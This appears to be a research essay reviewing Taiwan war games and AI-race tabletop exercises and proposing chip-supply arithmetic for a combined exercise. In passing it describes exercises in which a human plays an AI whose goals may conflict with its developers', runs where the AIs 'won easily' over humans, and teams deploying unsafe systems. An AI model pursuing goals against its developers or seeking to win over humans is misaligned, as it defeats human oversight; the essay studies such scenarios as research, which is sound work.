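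The AI race could also give China a pretext for starting the conflict. At the launch of the CSIS report, Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, said that China could justify a quarantine by alleging violations of Chinese law, including in the making or export of chips. In a combined exercise, a new American or Taiwanese export rule could give China grounds for such a claim. The players would then have caused the crisis themselves, which is more informative than having the organizers introduce it on the first morning.

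### Who gets the remaining electricity

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, ran a tabletop exercise on the same weakness with a research center at a Taiwanese university in summer 2025. FDD's *Chinese Coercion of Taiwan's Energy Lifelines* (2025) describes five teams, which played China, Taiwan, the United States, Japan and a group of other partners.

In the first scenario, the China team spread rumors of blackouts, broke into the power grid's control systems and quietly pressed Qatar to delay gas shipments. No other team challenged China directly. The US team offered to replace the gas in return for Taiwanese investment in the United States.

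The organizers then wrote two sequels. In one, the United States intervenes and escorts gas tankers to Taiwan. In the other, it rules out escorts, and the G7 issues a joint statement. The exercise can therefore show how the teams behave with and without American help, but not whether a US government would help.

FDD estimates that cutting the gas supply to a trickle would halve the capacity of Taiwan's grid. This is about what one would expect, since gas generates almost half of the island's electricity. Coal generates another 30 percent. Subtracting both gives a rough check on the CSIS model:

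100 − 50 − 30 = 20 percent

CSIS also calculated that if nothing got through the blockade, electricity production would fall to 20 percent once the coal ran out, which it said is enough only for emergency services. With larger fuel stocks and other preparations, production would still be at 80 percent in week eight. Assumptions about Taiwan's fuel stocks may therefore matter as much for the chip plants as anything the players do in the first two months.

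Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan’s electricity, war game warns* (2025) states that all manufacturing, including chips, stops at 20 percent, and presents this level as a finding of the 26 games. But the sentence it quotes comes from a separate analysis of whether an airlift could keep Taiwan's population alive. The manufacturing claim is plausible, given what CSIS said about emergency services, but it describes a nearly complete cutoff, and the convoys got through in most of the scenarios with American intervention.

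FDD's exercise is more useful for the 50 percent level, where the government can choose who gets electricity. Taiwan's leaders had to decide whether to prioritize homes and hospitals or industry, including chipmakers such as TSMC. In the scenario with American escorts, they told the energy companies to halve generation, prioritized households and essential services, and suspended most industrial use. The players expected export industries to be preparing to shut down by day 7.

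In the scenario without escorts, Taiwan's coast guard tried to keep a corridor open for up to two coal ships and one gas tanker a day. If that failed, the government planned to cut industrial power by at least 5 percent. It seems odd that Taiwan planned a much smaller cut when it had less help. The figures probably reflect what the players discussed more than a calculation of supply, so they are a poor choice for a designer to copy into a model.

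The Taiwan and US teams disagreed over priorities. Taiwan's team put households first when it cut generation by half. In the scenario without escorts, the US team's only dedicated energy measure was to prioritize American gas for chip manufacturing, which left other civilian needs exposed. Some participants thought Washington might make a private deal to keep the chip plants running and sideline Taipei. Players also saw a fall in chip production as the likely trigger for wider intervention, so the power cut could affect the war too.

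Neither exercise calculates how many chips Taiwan could still make. CSIS gives a weekly figure for electricity, and FDD shows why governments would argue over who gets it. A combined exercise could treat the CSIS figure as the electricity available each week, let Taiwan's players divide it up, and let the American players bargain for a share for the plants that make AI chips. The designer would need to find out separately how much power those plants use and how long they take to restart.

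China can also destroy the grid instead of starving it of fuel. In the CSIS game, each ton of bombs removes 8.2 megawatts of generating capacity, and Taiwan repairs 1,738 megawatts a week. If Taiwan has strengthened its grid beforehand, each ton removes only 4.1 megawatts and repairs double to 3,476. The weekly tonnage that just cancels out the repairs is:

- Normal grid: 1,738 / 8.2 ≈ 212 tons
- Strengthened grid: 3,476 / 4.1 ≈ 848 tons

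The designers estimate that, with a stronger grid, China would need four times as much effort to stop the recovery. That estimate covers the whole island, and one well-placed hit on the lines to a chip plant could matter more than the island-wide total.

### Whether China attacks American forces first

Many American games start with Chinese missiles hitting US bases. The experts in the Syracuse exercise came to doubt that a war would start this way when they had to plan the attack themselves. About half were specialists on the Chinese military or the Communist Party, and others had served in the State Department, the Pentagon or the CIA.

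The organizers, writing in War on the Rocks, report that most participants arrived expecting a surprise attack on American forces. Such an attack made little sense for Beijing. An American president would find it hard to start a war with China if China had not attacked any Americans, so by striking US bases China would lose its best chance of keeping the United States out. The organizers think the president's difficulty also explains why so many games begin with the strike, since a designer who wants American and Chinese forces to fight needs some way to start the fighting.

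The group debated three main plans. China could fire a limited number of missiles and then issue an ultimatum, escalate gradually without attacking US forces, or try to cripple those forces at the outset. The scenario that seemed most plausible combined precise strikes on Taiwan's military with generous terms, such as local autonomy and the survival of democratic institutions. Participants doubted that Taiwan would believe such a promise after what happened in Hong Kong. They disagreed sharply about a blockade. Some saw it as an ideal way to apply pressure gradually, while others thought it would prompt the US Navy to intervene and give Taiwan time to prepare.

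The organizers acknowledge that the participants may have overcorrected for what they saw as American misunderstandings, and that nobody had access to Chinese plans. The participants all planned for Beijing, so no opposing team tested whether Washington would hold back. The criticism is still persuasive, partly because experts at a separate workshop in London made a similar one. They were given a scenario in which China attacks Taiwan and American bases across the Pacific at once, and they called it atypical. They expected China to move from a blockade to missile strikes and only then to an invasion, with pauses in which the war could end.

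For a combined exercise, the main problem with the surprise attack is that the US team no longer has to decide whether Taiwan is worth a war. After an attack on Guam, the team would probably fight whatever the state of the AI race. If China spares American forces, the team has to make that decision, and US dependence on Taiwanese chips may affect it. The gentler opening also allows an outcome that the invasion games rarely produce, in which Taiwan accepts terms and China gains control of the island's chip plants more or less intact.

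### Nuclear escalation

A designer also has to decide whether to include nuclear weapons and who can introduce them. *Confronting Armageddon* (Cancian 2024) reports on 15 runs of the invasion game in which CSIS and MIT added nuclear weapons and moved the scenario to 2028. The 85 participants played military commanders who could recommend nuclear use or a negotiated settlement. The organizers varied China's nuclear posture and whether the US team could strike the Chinese mainland.

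In 12 runs, China's invasion force faced defeat, and in 7 of those the China team recommended using nuclear weapons. The results depended heavily on the American response:

- Two US teams withdrew and left China with an enclave on Taiwan.
- One attacked China's nuclear forces, and this run also ended with an enclave.
- Three attacked cities or targets inside them, and each time the result was a global nuclear war.
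- One used nuclear weapons against Chinese forces in the battle for Taiwan, which restored the situation from before the war.

Another US team used nuclear weapons first because it wrongly believed it was losing. No side won completely in any run. Cancian concludes that offering China a way to back down did more to prevent nuclear use than threats did.

The players chose to escalate, but the rules made escalation more likely. In the combat model, China tends to succeed early and then lose its landing fleet, so its position became increasingly unsustainable between weeks three and five. A different model might have produced fewer desperate China teams. Cancian warns that nobody can infer the probability of nuclear use from these runs, since players representing political leaders might have decided differently.

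The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wrote much more of the escalation into its scenario. *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan* (Keay and Peters, 2026) describes TIDALWAVE II, a four-turn game run once, in October 2025, with 15 players. The game begins three weeks into a war in 2030. China has already dropped its promise not to use nuclear weapons first, American forces are at their second-highest level of alert, and the United States has less than 40 percent of the fuel and munitions it needs in some categories.

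The US team held back for three turns. In the last turn, with its conventional weapons and jet fuel nearly gone, it launched a limited nuclear strike on Chinese air bases, including some on the mainland. The China team never seriously considered using nuclear weapons first because it was winning. Its members said afterwards that they would have considered nuclear airbursts over air bases in the continental United States. Such an attack could also damage the power lines and networks that data centers depend on, although data centers were not the target.

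Keay and Peters contrast their result with the CSIS finding that China might use nuclear weapons as a last resort. The two findings are compatible, because in both games the side that turned to nuclear weapons was the one struggling in the conventional war. In the Heritage game, that was the side the organizers had left short of fuel and munitions.

They also conclude that nuclear escalation could stay below a large-scale exchange. One run provides very little support for this. The game ended on the turn of the first nuclear strike, and they write that a large-scale exchange would have followed if play had continued.

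The Institute for Indo-Pacific Security's *Nuclear Escalation Control in a Taiwan Strait Crisis* describes a three-move exercise, set in 2028, that the Sasakawa Peace Foundation held with an American and a Taiwanese institute. Retired senior officials played Japan, the United States and Taiwan. There was no China team, so the organizers decided everything China did. Its actions ranged from disrupting an election to putting missile submarines to sea and hinting at nuclear war, but no one used nuclear weapons.

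The main result was that the allies stayed together more easily than the organizers expected. Taiwan asked for the protection of American nuclear weapons. Japan decided to allow them on its soil, but the US team didn't accept the offer. The exercise provides no evidence on whether China would make nuclear threats, or whether it would stop if the allies stood firm.

The game is more useful for the attention channel. At the start of the third move, the organizers announced that China had cut all contact between leaders and between armed forces. The US team responded by sending a trusted emissary to Beijing with a private warning. A designer could add an AI accident at this point and see whether the players still include it in the emissary's message. The loss of contact would be an inject, but the players would choose what to say.

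The US team had also begun restricting high-tech exports to China in the second move. In FDD's scenario without escorts, Washington moved to tighten limits on China's access to advanced chips and joined Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands in reviewing exports of chipmaking equipment. In both exercises, a Taiwan crisis led the United States to escalate the technology contest before any war had begun. Neither exercise examines how this would affect Chinese AI development or how a China team that cares about AI would react.

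Most combined exercises probably don't need a nuclear exchange, since a global nuclear war would leave very little about AI governance to study. CSIS excluded nuclear weapons from its blockade game. Excluding them keeps play on the subject, but players who know the war can't turn nuclear may take risks that a real government would avoid. It may be better to let teams make nuclear threats and to end the run if a team decides to carry one out.

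### Whether technology changes Beijing's decision

All of these exercises take for granted that China has decided to act against Taiwan, or ask only how it would do so. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, came closer to asking why. Boyd, Gady and Nouwens (2023), in *Deterrence Failure in a Cross-Strait Conflict*, describe a workshop on three invented futures with different technological outlooks:

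| Year | Technology | Military balance | Other countries | What Beijing does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | No clear advantage | No clear advantage | Hedge between the two | Blockade |
| 2032 | Clear US advantage | No clear advantage | Mostly support the US | Invasion |
| 2037 | Clear Chinese advantage | Favors China | Mostly support China | Missile and air strikes |

The 2032 scenario comes closest to the motive channel. China's AI research has fallen behind, partly because political purges have caught several of its leading figures. The armed forces fear that the United States will have a big lead in military AI by the middle of the century, and the leadership decides that it is "now or never". But the leaders also fear that American troops will soon have a permanent base on Taiwan, which could by itself be reason enough to attack.

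The workshop can't show that technology changed Beijing's decision to attack. The organizers wrote the attack into all three futures, so Beijing attacks both when it is behind in technology and when it is ahead. Participants only commented on how plausible the attack was. Even if Beijing's behavior had differed, the difference could have had several explanations, because alliances and China's domestic politics change along with the technology.

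The participants also said little about whether falling behind in technology would affect a decision to attack. They skipped technology in the 2027 scenario and spent relatively little time on this question in the 2032 scenario. They discussed technology at length in the 2037 scenario, but mostly how drones, cyberattacks and quantum sensors would change the fighting.

Boyd and colleagues nevertheless offer the useful hypothesis that expectations about new technology could matter well before the technology itself affects the military balance. China's leaders have a reason to wait if they expect a large advantage later, and a reason to act now if they expect the United States to pull ahead. Boyd and colleagues expect the technology itself to have little effect within 15 years, because armed forces take so long to adopt it, but that timescale now looks doubtful for AI, which has advanced very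 quickly since 2023.

This is their reasoning and not a result of the workshop, but an exercise could test it by changing only the forecast the China team receives and allowing the team to do nothing. The forecast should also be uncertain, because a China team that knows its exact position in the AI race has a much easier decision than the real leadership would. Boyd and colleagues point out that governments have only partial information about a rival's research, and that Chinese officials may exaggerate their country's progress to please their superiors.

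## Modeling the AI race and letting players act against Taiwan

In a game about the AI race, unlike in most Taiwan war games, the China team can blockade Taiwan, invade it or leave it alone throughout, so organizers can observe the decision to use force.

People seem to predict a decision better by role-playing it than by thinking about it. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2019), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, cite research in which experts and novices both did very badly at forecasting decisions in conflicts when asked to imagine themselves on the other side. Groups that played the roles and interacted with each other did much better. Nobody can yet check the predictions of a game about AGI against real events, but the result is a reason to let a China team decide what to do about Taiwan instead of asking a panel whether China would attack.

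### How Intelligence Rising works

Intelligence Rising began in 2017 as a free-form role-play in which players could take any action and the facilitator decided the outcome. Its designers gave it a fixed structure in 2019 and an online version in 2020. The 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues review took place between September 2020 and July 2024.

The players form four teams, two representing the governments of the United States and China and two representing technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. In the 2019 version, each government had a president and a defense minister, and each company had a chief executive and a head of its AI lab.

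The slides for players, Intelligence Rising's *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, give a length of four to six rounds of about half an hour. A round goes roughly like this:

1. The teams negotiate with each other.
2. Each team chooses two policy actions. These can be anything the players think of, such as a ban on chip exports, a spying operation or a blockade of Taiwan. At least one has to be public.
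3. Each team assigns its AI researchers to projects, openly or in secret.
4. The facilitator resolves all the moves at once, so nobody can react to another team's move until the next round.
5. The facilitator describes how the world has changed and settles any secret moves in private.

Every team has scores for hard power, soft power, cyber power and budget, which the facilitator uses to resolve policy actions. A China team would use hard power against Taiwan and cyber power to steal an American company's research. The facilitator rolls six-sided dice, and a 5 or 6 is a success.

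Research follows a technology tree, a chart of which advances depend on which. The online version has two branches, one for language and understanding of the world, and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Basic research unlocks the next of four levels. Teams can also develop products and capabilities that change their scores, such as automated propaganda, which adds soft power. Some applications create "concerns", such as disinformation, which lower global stability unless someone deals with them.

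The fourth level leads to "radically transformative AI", which the designers expect to change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team wins if it develops such a system safely, or if it keeps a three-point lead in one of its powers for a full round. Everyone loses if a team deploys an unsafe system or if global stability falls to zero. Stability starts at 7 out of 10 and may be down to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, when a war over Taiwan could bring it to zero.

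Dice rolls determine whether the finished system is safe. Companies that have neglected safety research often rush to catch up just before deployment. In almost all games, the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team the option to wait, but safety concerns never led a team to do so.

Every second turn (four simulated years), a dice roll also decides an American election, with adjustments for conditions including unemployment and foreign interference. American teams often spend their policy actions on winning it. The facilitators found that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president was usually very disruptive, because the new administration broke with earlier agreements and other states could no longer rely on them.

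With two turns per election, each turn of Intelligence Rising covers two years. Most runs of the CSIS invasion game covered about three weeks, and the fixed runs of its blockade game covered 20 weeks, so either war would fit into one turn. Players announce a move against Taiwan and learn the result, but they can't organize convoys, argue over the island's electricity or offer China a way out during the crisis. To cover both AI development and a Taiwan conflict, a designer could keep long turns for research and switch to turns of a week or a month when someone moves against Taiwan.

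### What happened when China moved on Taiwan

According to the facilitators, Taiwan "often comes up but is not determinative". Military force rarely played a major role before the end of a game. When it did, it was usually because of Taiwan or a naval blockade of China, and the facilitators considered the effect important but not a "game changer".

The same paper reports that in the recent games where compute drove China's policy toward Taiwan, the Chinese military invaded and took over TSMC's plants. This set American and other Western companies back significantly, since they could then get chips only from plants elsewhere. In some cases, China could restart the captured plants and increase its own compute. The Chinese company was usually ready to help, because the players on the two Chinese teams tended to sit together and plan jointly without being told to.

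A significant setback for the leading companies seems important in a game about who builds advanced AI first. Part of the explanation may be that "not determinative" describes the early games better than the late ones. The summary covers four years of games, and the seizures come from the most recent ones, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't say how many. Compute also became more important over time. In 2019 the designers treated talented researchers as the scarce resource, and they later built a separate mechanism for compute because a participant asked for one.

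The dice may be another part of the explanation. A team's research capacity is a single number that covers researchers, data and compute, and a chip blockade lowers it. In the 2019 rules, a team rolled one die for each unit of talent on a project. Suppose that one success is enough for a breakthrough, and that a blockade cuts an American company from six dice to three. Its chance of a breakthrough in that turn changes as follows:

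- Before the blockade: 1 − (2/3)⁶ ≈ 91 percent
- After the blockade: 1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 70 percent

The company has lost half its capacity but will probably still get its breakthrough on time. The numbers are only an illustration, but under any rule of this kind, a disruption slows research and can't stop it unless it removes every die. The finding that chip disruptions "slow but don't stop AI" is therefore probably partly a result of the rules.

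Late events can outweigh an earlier loss of chips in deciding how a game ends. In the Paris game that TIME attended, the threat of an invasion arose early, but an AI system ended the game after one team deployed it in 2027 without being sure it was safe. In other games, a theft of AI secrets or an attack on the leader came in the last turn.

A Taiwan conflict could still affect the ending without anyone noticing. More than one team often reaches transformative AI on the final turn, and each then makes its own safety roll. If each system has a 70 percent chance of being safe, the chance that two are both safe is only 49 percent (0.7 × 0.7). An invasion that slows the leader just enough for a rival to catch up would therefore make a catastrophe considerably more likely, but players would probably attribute the outcome to the dice rolls.

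The reported setback was "not determinative" only in the narrow sense that taking Taiwan didn't by itself settle who won. Taiwan may still have had a large effect. To measure it, organizers could save the state of a game just before an invasion and have several groups play on from there, half of them with TSMC's plants still working.

The share of games with an invasion is not the probability of one either. In the early free-form version, Avin and colleagues suggested that about one action in ten should be something the player considered only 10 percent likely. This helps players explore unusual futures, but a team with two policy actions a turn takes ten in a five-turn game, so a player who followed the advice would do something unlikely about once a game. For a China team, an invasion is an obvious choice. The findings also rest largely on the memories of three facilitators, who had filled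 in report forms for 17 of the 43 games.

The designers made AI progress in the game faster than they expected it to be in reality, partly so that the geopolitics would still look familiar when advanced AI arrived. To their surprise, the pace turned out to be fairly realistic. The corporate teams were less realistic. In the games up to July 2024, they were large firms such as Alphabet and Microsoft, and startups appeared only as outside shocks. Axios later described a game with teams for companies like OpenAI and DeepSeek. A new version could no longer treat AI that speeds up AI research as a late surprise, because the leading companies already use it.

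The chip assumptions also need updating. The facilitators assumed that TSMC's production in Arizona would start in 2026 or 2027, and they warned in their paper that delays could make a real loss of Taiwan worse than it was in their games.

### Attacks by the team in second place

In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call this being "bad losers", and both the Chinese and American sides did it. Their example is a cyber operation in which China and Tencent try to halt Alphabet's project or steal the technology. Such attacks often had a good chance of succeeding because one bloc led in cyber power while the other led in AI research, which happened surprisingly often. Conflicts near the end also involved troops and autonomous weapons, and in a few games nuclear weapons.

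Attacking Taiwan is a poor way to stop a rival that is about to finish, because the rival already has its data centers and losing future chip supplies won't stop it in time. A China team that wants to slow the United States by taking Taiwan has to do so while the race still has years to run. This may be why the military moves before the endgame were mostly about Taiwan, while the later ones targeted the leader's AI project. A designer should record seizures of chip plants separately from attacks on AI projects, since a government might be willing to hack a data center but not to start a war over Taiwan.

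The facilitators think the runner-up attacks mainly out of fear. A state that expects its rival's AI to dominate the world may see deployment as a threat to its existence. The facilitators came to favor agreements in which both sides promise to respect each other's autonomy, whoever finishes first. But they name China's position on Taiwan among the disputes that could prevent such an agreement, because a government may refuse to sign if it has to give up a territorial aim. The dispute over Taiwan could then damage AI governance even without a blockade or invasion.

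China may attack for reasons other than fear of losing. When two American companies raced each other and neglected safety, China sometimes responded with a military attack. It may have been concerned about an unsafe system, in which case a credible promise to slow down could have prevented the attack. A China team that fears American dominance would probably want more than that. Asking the team to write down its reasons before the facilitator rolls any dice would help distinguish these motives.

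These attacks are weaker evidence about real governments than they seem, because the players know the game is nearly over. A team that expects to lose on the next roll has nothing left to protect, and if its attack brings global stability down to zero, everyone else loses too. A real government would have to face the consequences of a war it started. Organizers could reduce this problem by not revealing which turn is last, or by adding a turn set five years after deployment.

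The facilitators never saw military conflict improve a game's outcome. It reduced the number of data centers, researchers and safety projects, and gave the survivors a strong reason to rush to deploy their systems.

### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The tabletop exercise behind the scenario *AI 2027* starts much later in the race. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, the nonprofit has run it more than 30 times, with players including AI researchers, congressional staff and journalists. The standard version begins in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that codes better than any human and China has stolen a copy. The organizers chose this point because they think major government intervention is unlikely before it, but expect governments to consider extreme moves afterwards.

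The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance moves the scenario's start to January 2028 in *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, its announcement of a session in Montreal. Participants play the US government, the leading company's management and safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs themselves. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world and rolls dice when the outcome of an action is uncertain.

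| | Intelligence Rising | AI Futures exercise |
|---|---|---|
| AI at the start | Close to current systems | As good as the best engineers at coding, or better |
| Time per turn | About 2 years | 1 to 3 months |
| How the AI behaves | Safety roll at deployment | A participant plays it |
| Who plays Taiwan | The facilitator | The facilitator |

Neither game has a Taiwan team, so no one is assigned to decide whether the island surrenders, rations power to TSMC or disables its own chip plants. A combined exercise probably needs at least one person to make those decisions.

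The most unusual feature is that a human plays the AI. Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, describes taking this role in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. Adler began by rolling dice to decide the AI's goals, which could match its developers' wishes, conflict with them or be a mixture. The AI then became more capable with each 30-minute round. Adler admits that a real superintelligence would come up with better plans. This also limits what a run can show about a war, because a human player may overlook ways such a system could win or prevent one.

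Most runs end with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The AI Futures Project reports that cyberattacks happen in every run, that China sometimes invades Taiwan, and that a few runs escalate to a world war. It does not say how many runs include an invasion. The organizers used the results of more than a dozen earlier exercises to write *AI 2027*, so a run that resembles that scenario is not independent support for it.

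Turns of one to three months suit a Taiwan crisis much better than turns of two years, but the facilitator has to improvise the war. One participant, commenting in *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, wanted a simulation that responded accurately to creative strategies, and felt that the game master had time only for quick rulings. That session took more than six hours instead of the official four. A designer could reduce the facilitator's work by preparing a blockade in advance, with a table of the fuel and chips left each month.

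### What the race pushed aside

The animal welfare game that illustrates the attention channel is adapted from this exercise. Sentient Futures set the game in January 2029, when China was introducing an AI-run system for raising caged chickens at home and in parts of Africa. In the first round, the US team banned cultivated meat. The animal advocates had some brief success early on, when vegan employees at an AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in animal farming. After the second round, the organizers announced that American labs had developed AGI, so the company could replace the strikers. The US government ordered it to fire them.

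Meanwhile, the governments were busy with the AI race. The United States tightened its controls on chip exports. China sped up its own chip production, made a deal with the European Union for components and began stockpiling food for a war. By the last turn, a third world war seemed close. In the organizers' account, none of this involved Taiwan, so it is only indirect evidence about a Taiwan crisis.

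The players chose most of this escalation themselves, and another run of the animal game had ended the same way. But the game was adapted from an AI race game, which made the race easy to act on, and the organizers write that next time they might require more actions to be about animals. Some of the drift therefore probably comes from the design, and no comparison group played without the threat of war.

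The threat of war also helped one part of the players' agenda, as several governments invested in alternative proteins because they worried about food supplies. Something similar could happen in AI governance. Ross Gruetzemacher told Axios that AI safety can sometimes remain a priority if it counts as part of national security. A Taiwan crisis might then push aside a treaty with China while speeding up work to protect AI systems from theft. An organizer who measured only the total time spent on "AI safety" would miss these opposite effects.

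Intelligence Rising has an optional rule that could help measure how a Taiwan crisis affects trust. In the few games where the teams agree to slow down or to develop advanced AI together, the facilitator asks each party in secret whether it is complying. Usually at least one is not. A designer could ask this question before and after a blockade of Taiwan, and at the same points in games without a blockade, to see whether the crisis leads to more defections.

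### How much losing Taiwan should matter

Some runs of the AI Futures exercise change which government takes AI risk seriously. In one based on a scenario similar to "Plan A", an unusually worried and competent American government led an international agreement to pause AI, and the humans won easily. In "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the worried and competent one, and it considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable. The other human players acted as they expected their real counterparts to act, and the AIs won easily.

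The China team had very little to bargain with, because the United States had much more compute and international influence. In the "Plan A" game, the United States proposed the pause, and China had good reason to accept, since it would probably lose the race otherwise. Even Brazil would not support China's counterproposal, because it was afraid to oppose Washington. In "Optimal China", Beijing had nothing comparable to offer an American government that was ahead and didn't worry about losing control of AI. A China team in this position might well consider force, and one of the exercise's designers thought it could have played more aggressively. But play started only about nine months before superintelligence, so the team had little time to act.

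In "Optimal China", conventional missile strikes destroyed data centers and much of the world's compute. Taiwan then became more important, because a month of its chip production was a larger share of the compute that remained. If strikes destroy half of the world's AI chips, each month of new production is twice as large relative to the remaining stock. Attacks on data centers can therefore create a reason to fight over Taiwan that neither side had at the start. A designer who tracks only new chips, and not those already installed, would miss this effect.

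Some critics think the AI Futures Project gives the loss of Taiwan too little weight. They consider a Chinese takeover fairly likely and expect it to matter unless AI improves itself extremely quickly. In the online discussion *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, one commenter wants the project to publish the rules of its exercise or revise its compute forecast. The commenter argues that China could gain about as much compute as the United States by cutting it off from Taiwanese chips. The leading American company in *AI 2027* can slow down and fix an unsafe AI because it is far enough ahead, but neither side could do that safely if they had equal compute.

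Another commenter's argument partly answers this criticism. A world war would also end trade between the United States and China, and the economic crisis could hold back AI in both countries. Cyberattacks or electromagnetic weapons could also bring down their power grids. This would delay dangerous AI, but it wouldn't necessarily preserve an American lead. People involved in the exercise have defended the way it divides compute among competing AIs, but their replies did not address the criticism about Taiwan.

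The disagreement seems to depend on how long the last part of the race takes. After an invasion, American companies would still have the chips they had already installed. If superintelligence is nine months away and most of the progress comes from better software, they may not need many more. If it is three years away, they would lose a much larger share of the chips they would have used. By starting so late, the AI Futures Project largely settles how much the lost supply matters before anyone plays. A designer could test this by running the same invasion from both starting points and asking each China team, before it decides, how much it expects to gain from taking the island.

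## Linking the war to AI development through chips and time

Nobody seems to have published an exercise that models both a war over Taiwan and the AI race in detail. Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures exercise come closest, but in both the facilitator has to settle the war with a quick ruling. A designer who wants to model both in detail has to work out how damage in Taiwan reduces the world's compute, how much this slows AI development, and how to fit a war lasting weeks into a game that covers years.

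Much of this is arithmetic the organizers can do before anyone plays. The results are rough, but a written rule has an advantage over a facilitator's guess because a critic can see which assumption produced the outcome and try a different one.

### How much of the chip supply is in Taiwan

In March 2025, Fortune reported that Taiwan accounted for more than 90 percent of advanced chip production. That December, Semafor gave the same figure for TSMC. The difference matters because TSMC's first Arizona plant was already producing chips by then and would probably survive a war in the Taiwan Strait. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, which the research organization Epoch AI updated in November 2026, AI chips still come almost entirely from a single company in Taiwan. There seems to be no recent public figure for the share made on the island itself, so a 90 percent loss is a reasonable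 starting assumption rather than a measured value.

A processor also has to go through advanced packaging, which joins it to its memory. TSMC's version, CoWoS, is in short supply. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) estimates that its capacity will reach 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, with plans for 260,000 by 2028. Some wafers from Arizona still have to be sent to Taiwan for this step. Customers have begun to use other packaging companies, including Amkor and UMC, but UMC is also Taiwanese. DIGITIMES's *CoWoS吃緊不找三星英特爾？* (2026) reported on December 4 that the chip chief at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, is staying with TSMC and other Taiwanese suppliers despite the shortage and wants them to expand faster.

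The production step with the least capacity outside Taiwan limits how much of the AI chip supply survives a war. Suppose 15 percent of AI wafers come from plants outside Taiwan, but only 5 percent of packaging capacity is outside it. Only 5 percent of the normal supply would survive, and a wargame designer who counted only wafer plants would overestimate the surviving supply threefold.

These shares will change. According to the Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026), TSMC raised its planned American investment to $265 billion in July, bringing the total to 12 chip and packaging facilities. When the plan was still $165 billion, the Stimson Center expected most advanced chips to keep coming from Taiwan for the foreseeable future. An exercise set in 2030 should probably assume a smaller loss of chip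 supply than one set in 2027, but its designer should count only the plants and packaging lines likely to be running by 2030.

### A rule for next year's compute

A simple rule is enough for most exercises:

next year's compute = surviving stock + (normal new supply × share not lost)

Suppose the world has 100 units of compute and would normally have 300 a year later. The normal new supply is 200 units. If a war removes 90 percent of it and damages no data centers, 20 new units arrive:

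100 + (200 × 0.1) = 120

Compute still grows, but by 20 percent instead of 200 percent.

To use real figures, a designer needs a unit that covers different chips. Epoch AI counts chips in H100-equivalents, a unit named after a widely used Nvidia chip. According to its *AI Chip Owners*, a chip that can do 2.3 times as many basic operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that the stock tripled that year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Together these give a rough estimate for the end of 2026, in millions of H100-equivalents:

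- Stock at the end of 2024: 20 / 3 ≈ 6.7
- Added in 2025: 20 − 6.7 = 13.3
- Added in 2026: 13.3 × 2.5 ≈ 33
- Stock at the end of 2026: 20 + 33 = 53
- Normal new supply in 2027: 33 × 2.5 ≈ 83

The summaries in Epoch AI's *AI chips* include a separate figure from November 2026 of 2.6-fold growth in a year, which would bring the stock to 52 million. The two estimates agree well, although they draw on the same sales data. In May, Epoch AI had expected about threefold growth, which would bring the stock to 60 million.

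If Taiwan's plants stop for all of 2027 and 90 percent of the new supply disappears, the stock at the end of the year is:

53 + (83 × 0.1) ≈ 61 million

Without a war it would be 136 million. The world ends the year with 45 percent of the compute it would otherwise have had, an amount it would normally have reached in about two months.

The gap widens if the plants stay closed. After two years, if production outside Taiwan keeps growing at the normal rate, the world has about 82 million H100-equivalents, less than a quarter of the 344 million it would otherwise have. A game that ends soon after the fighting will leave out most of this loss.

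The 90 percent figure also assumes that the plants are closed for the whole year. To estimate the loss from a shorter closure, a military result has to be converted into weeks of closure, and the time needed to restart the plants matters much more than the length of the battle. If a siege lasts 10 weeks and the plants need another 16 to restart, they are closed for half the year, so the lost share is 0.9 × 0.5 = 45 percent and the stock grows to about 99 million. Three weeks of fighting with an immediate restart would remove only about 5 percent of the year's supply.

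Small changes in Taiwan's share also have a large effect. If the loss is 80 percent instead of 90, the surviving supply doubles, and the stock grows by 31 percent instead of 16. The organizers should try at least two values for the share.

### What could make the loss larger or smaller

The table changes one assumption at a time. Every row except the first assumes that 90 percent of new supply is lost throughout 2027.

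| Case | Stock at the end of 2027, millions | Change over the year |
|---|---|---|
| No war | 136 | +157% |
| New supply lost, data centers intact | 61 | +16% |
| 22% of the existing stock also destroyed | 50 | −6% |
| Reserve equal to three months of normal supply | 82 | +55% |

**Destroyed data centers** are the main way the stock could shrink. Only 8.3 million new H100-equivalents arrive in a year of war, so the stock shrinks if more than 16 percent of the existing chips are lost. The 86 sites in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* held an estimated 44 percent of global AI compute in September 2026, so destroying half of the compute at those sites would remove 22 percent of the world's stock, as in the table. But most of the targets would be in the United States, and a China team that attacked them would start a much larger war than one over Taiwan. A cyberattack or a power failure might put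 data centers out of use for only a few weeks, so the designer should treat those losses as temporary.

Stockpiles would delay the effect because some chips would already be sold but not yet installed when a war began. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were operating if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. Companies could keep opening new data centers for three to six months after the last shipment from Taiwan. The estimate of 53 million already includes these chips, so a designer who added them would count them twice. It excludes the unsold inventory of Nvidia and other suppliers, which would add a little to the supply.

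A deliberate reserve of three months' supply would help more but would be hard to build. Customers already want more chips than TSMC can package, so stockpiling chips would keep them from companies that could be using them. Chips also become outdated quickly. If a government team builds a reserve, the game should slow that team's AI progress before the war.

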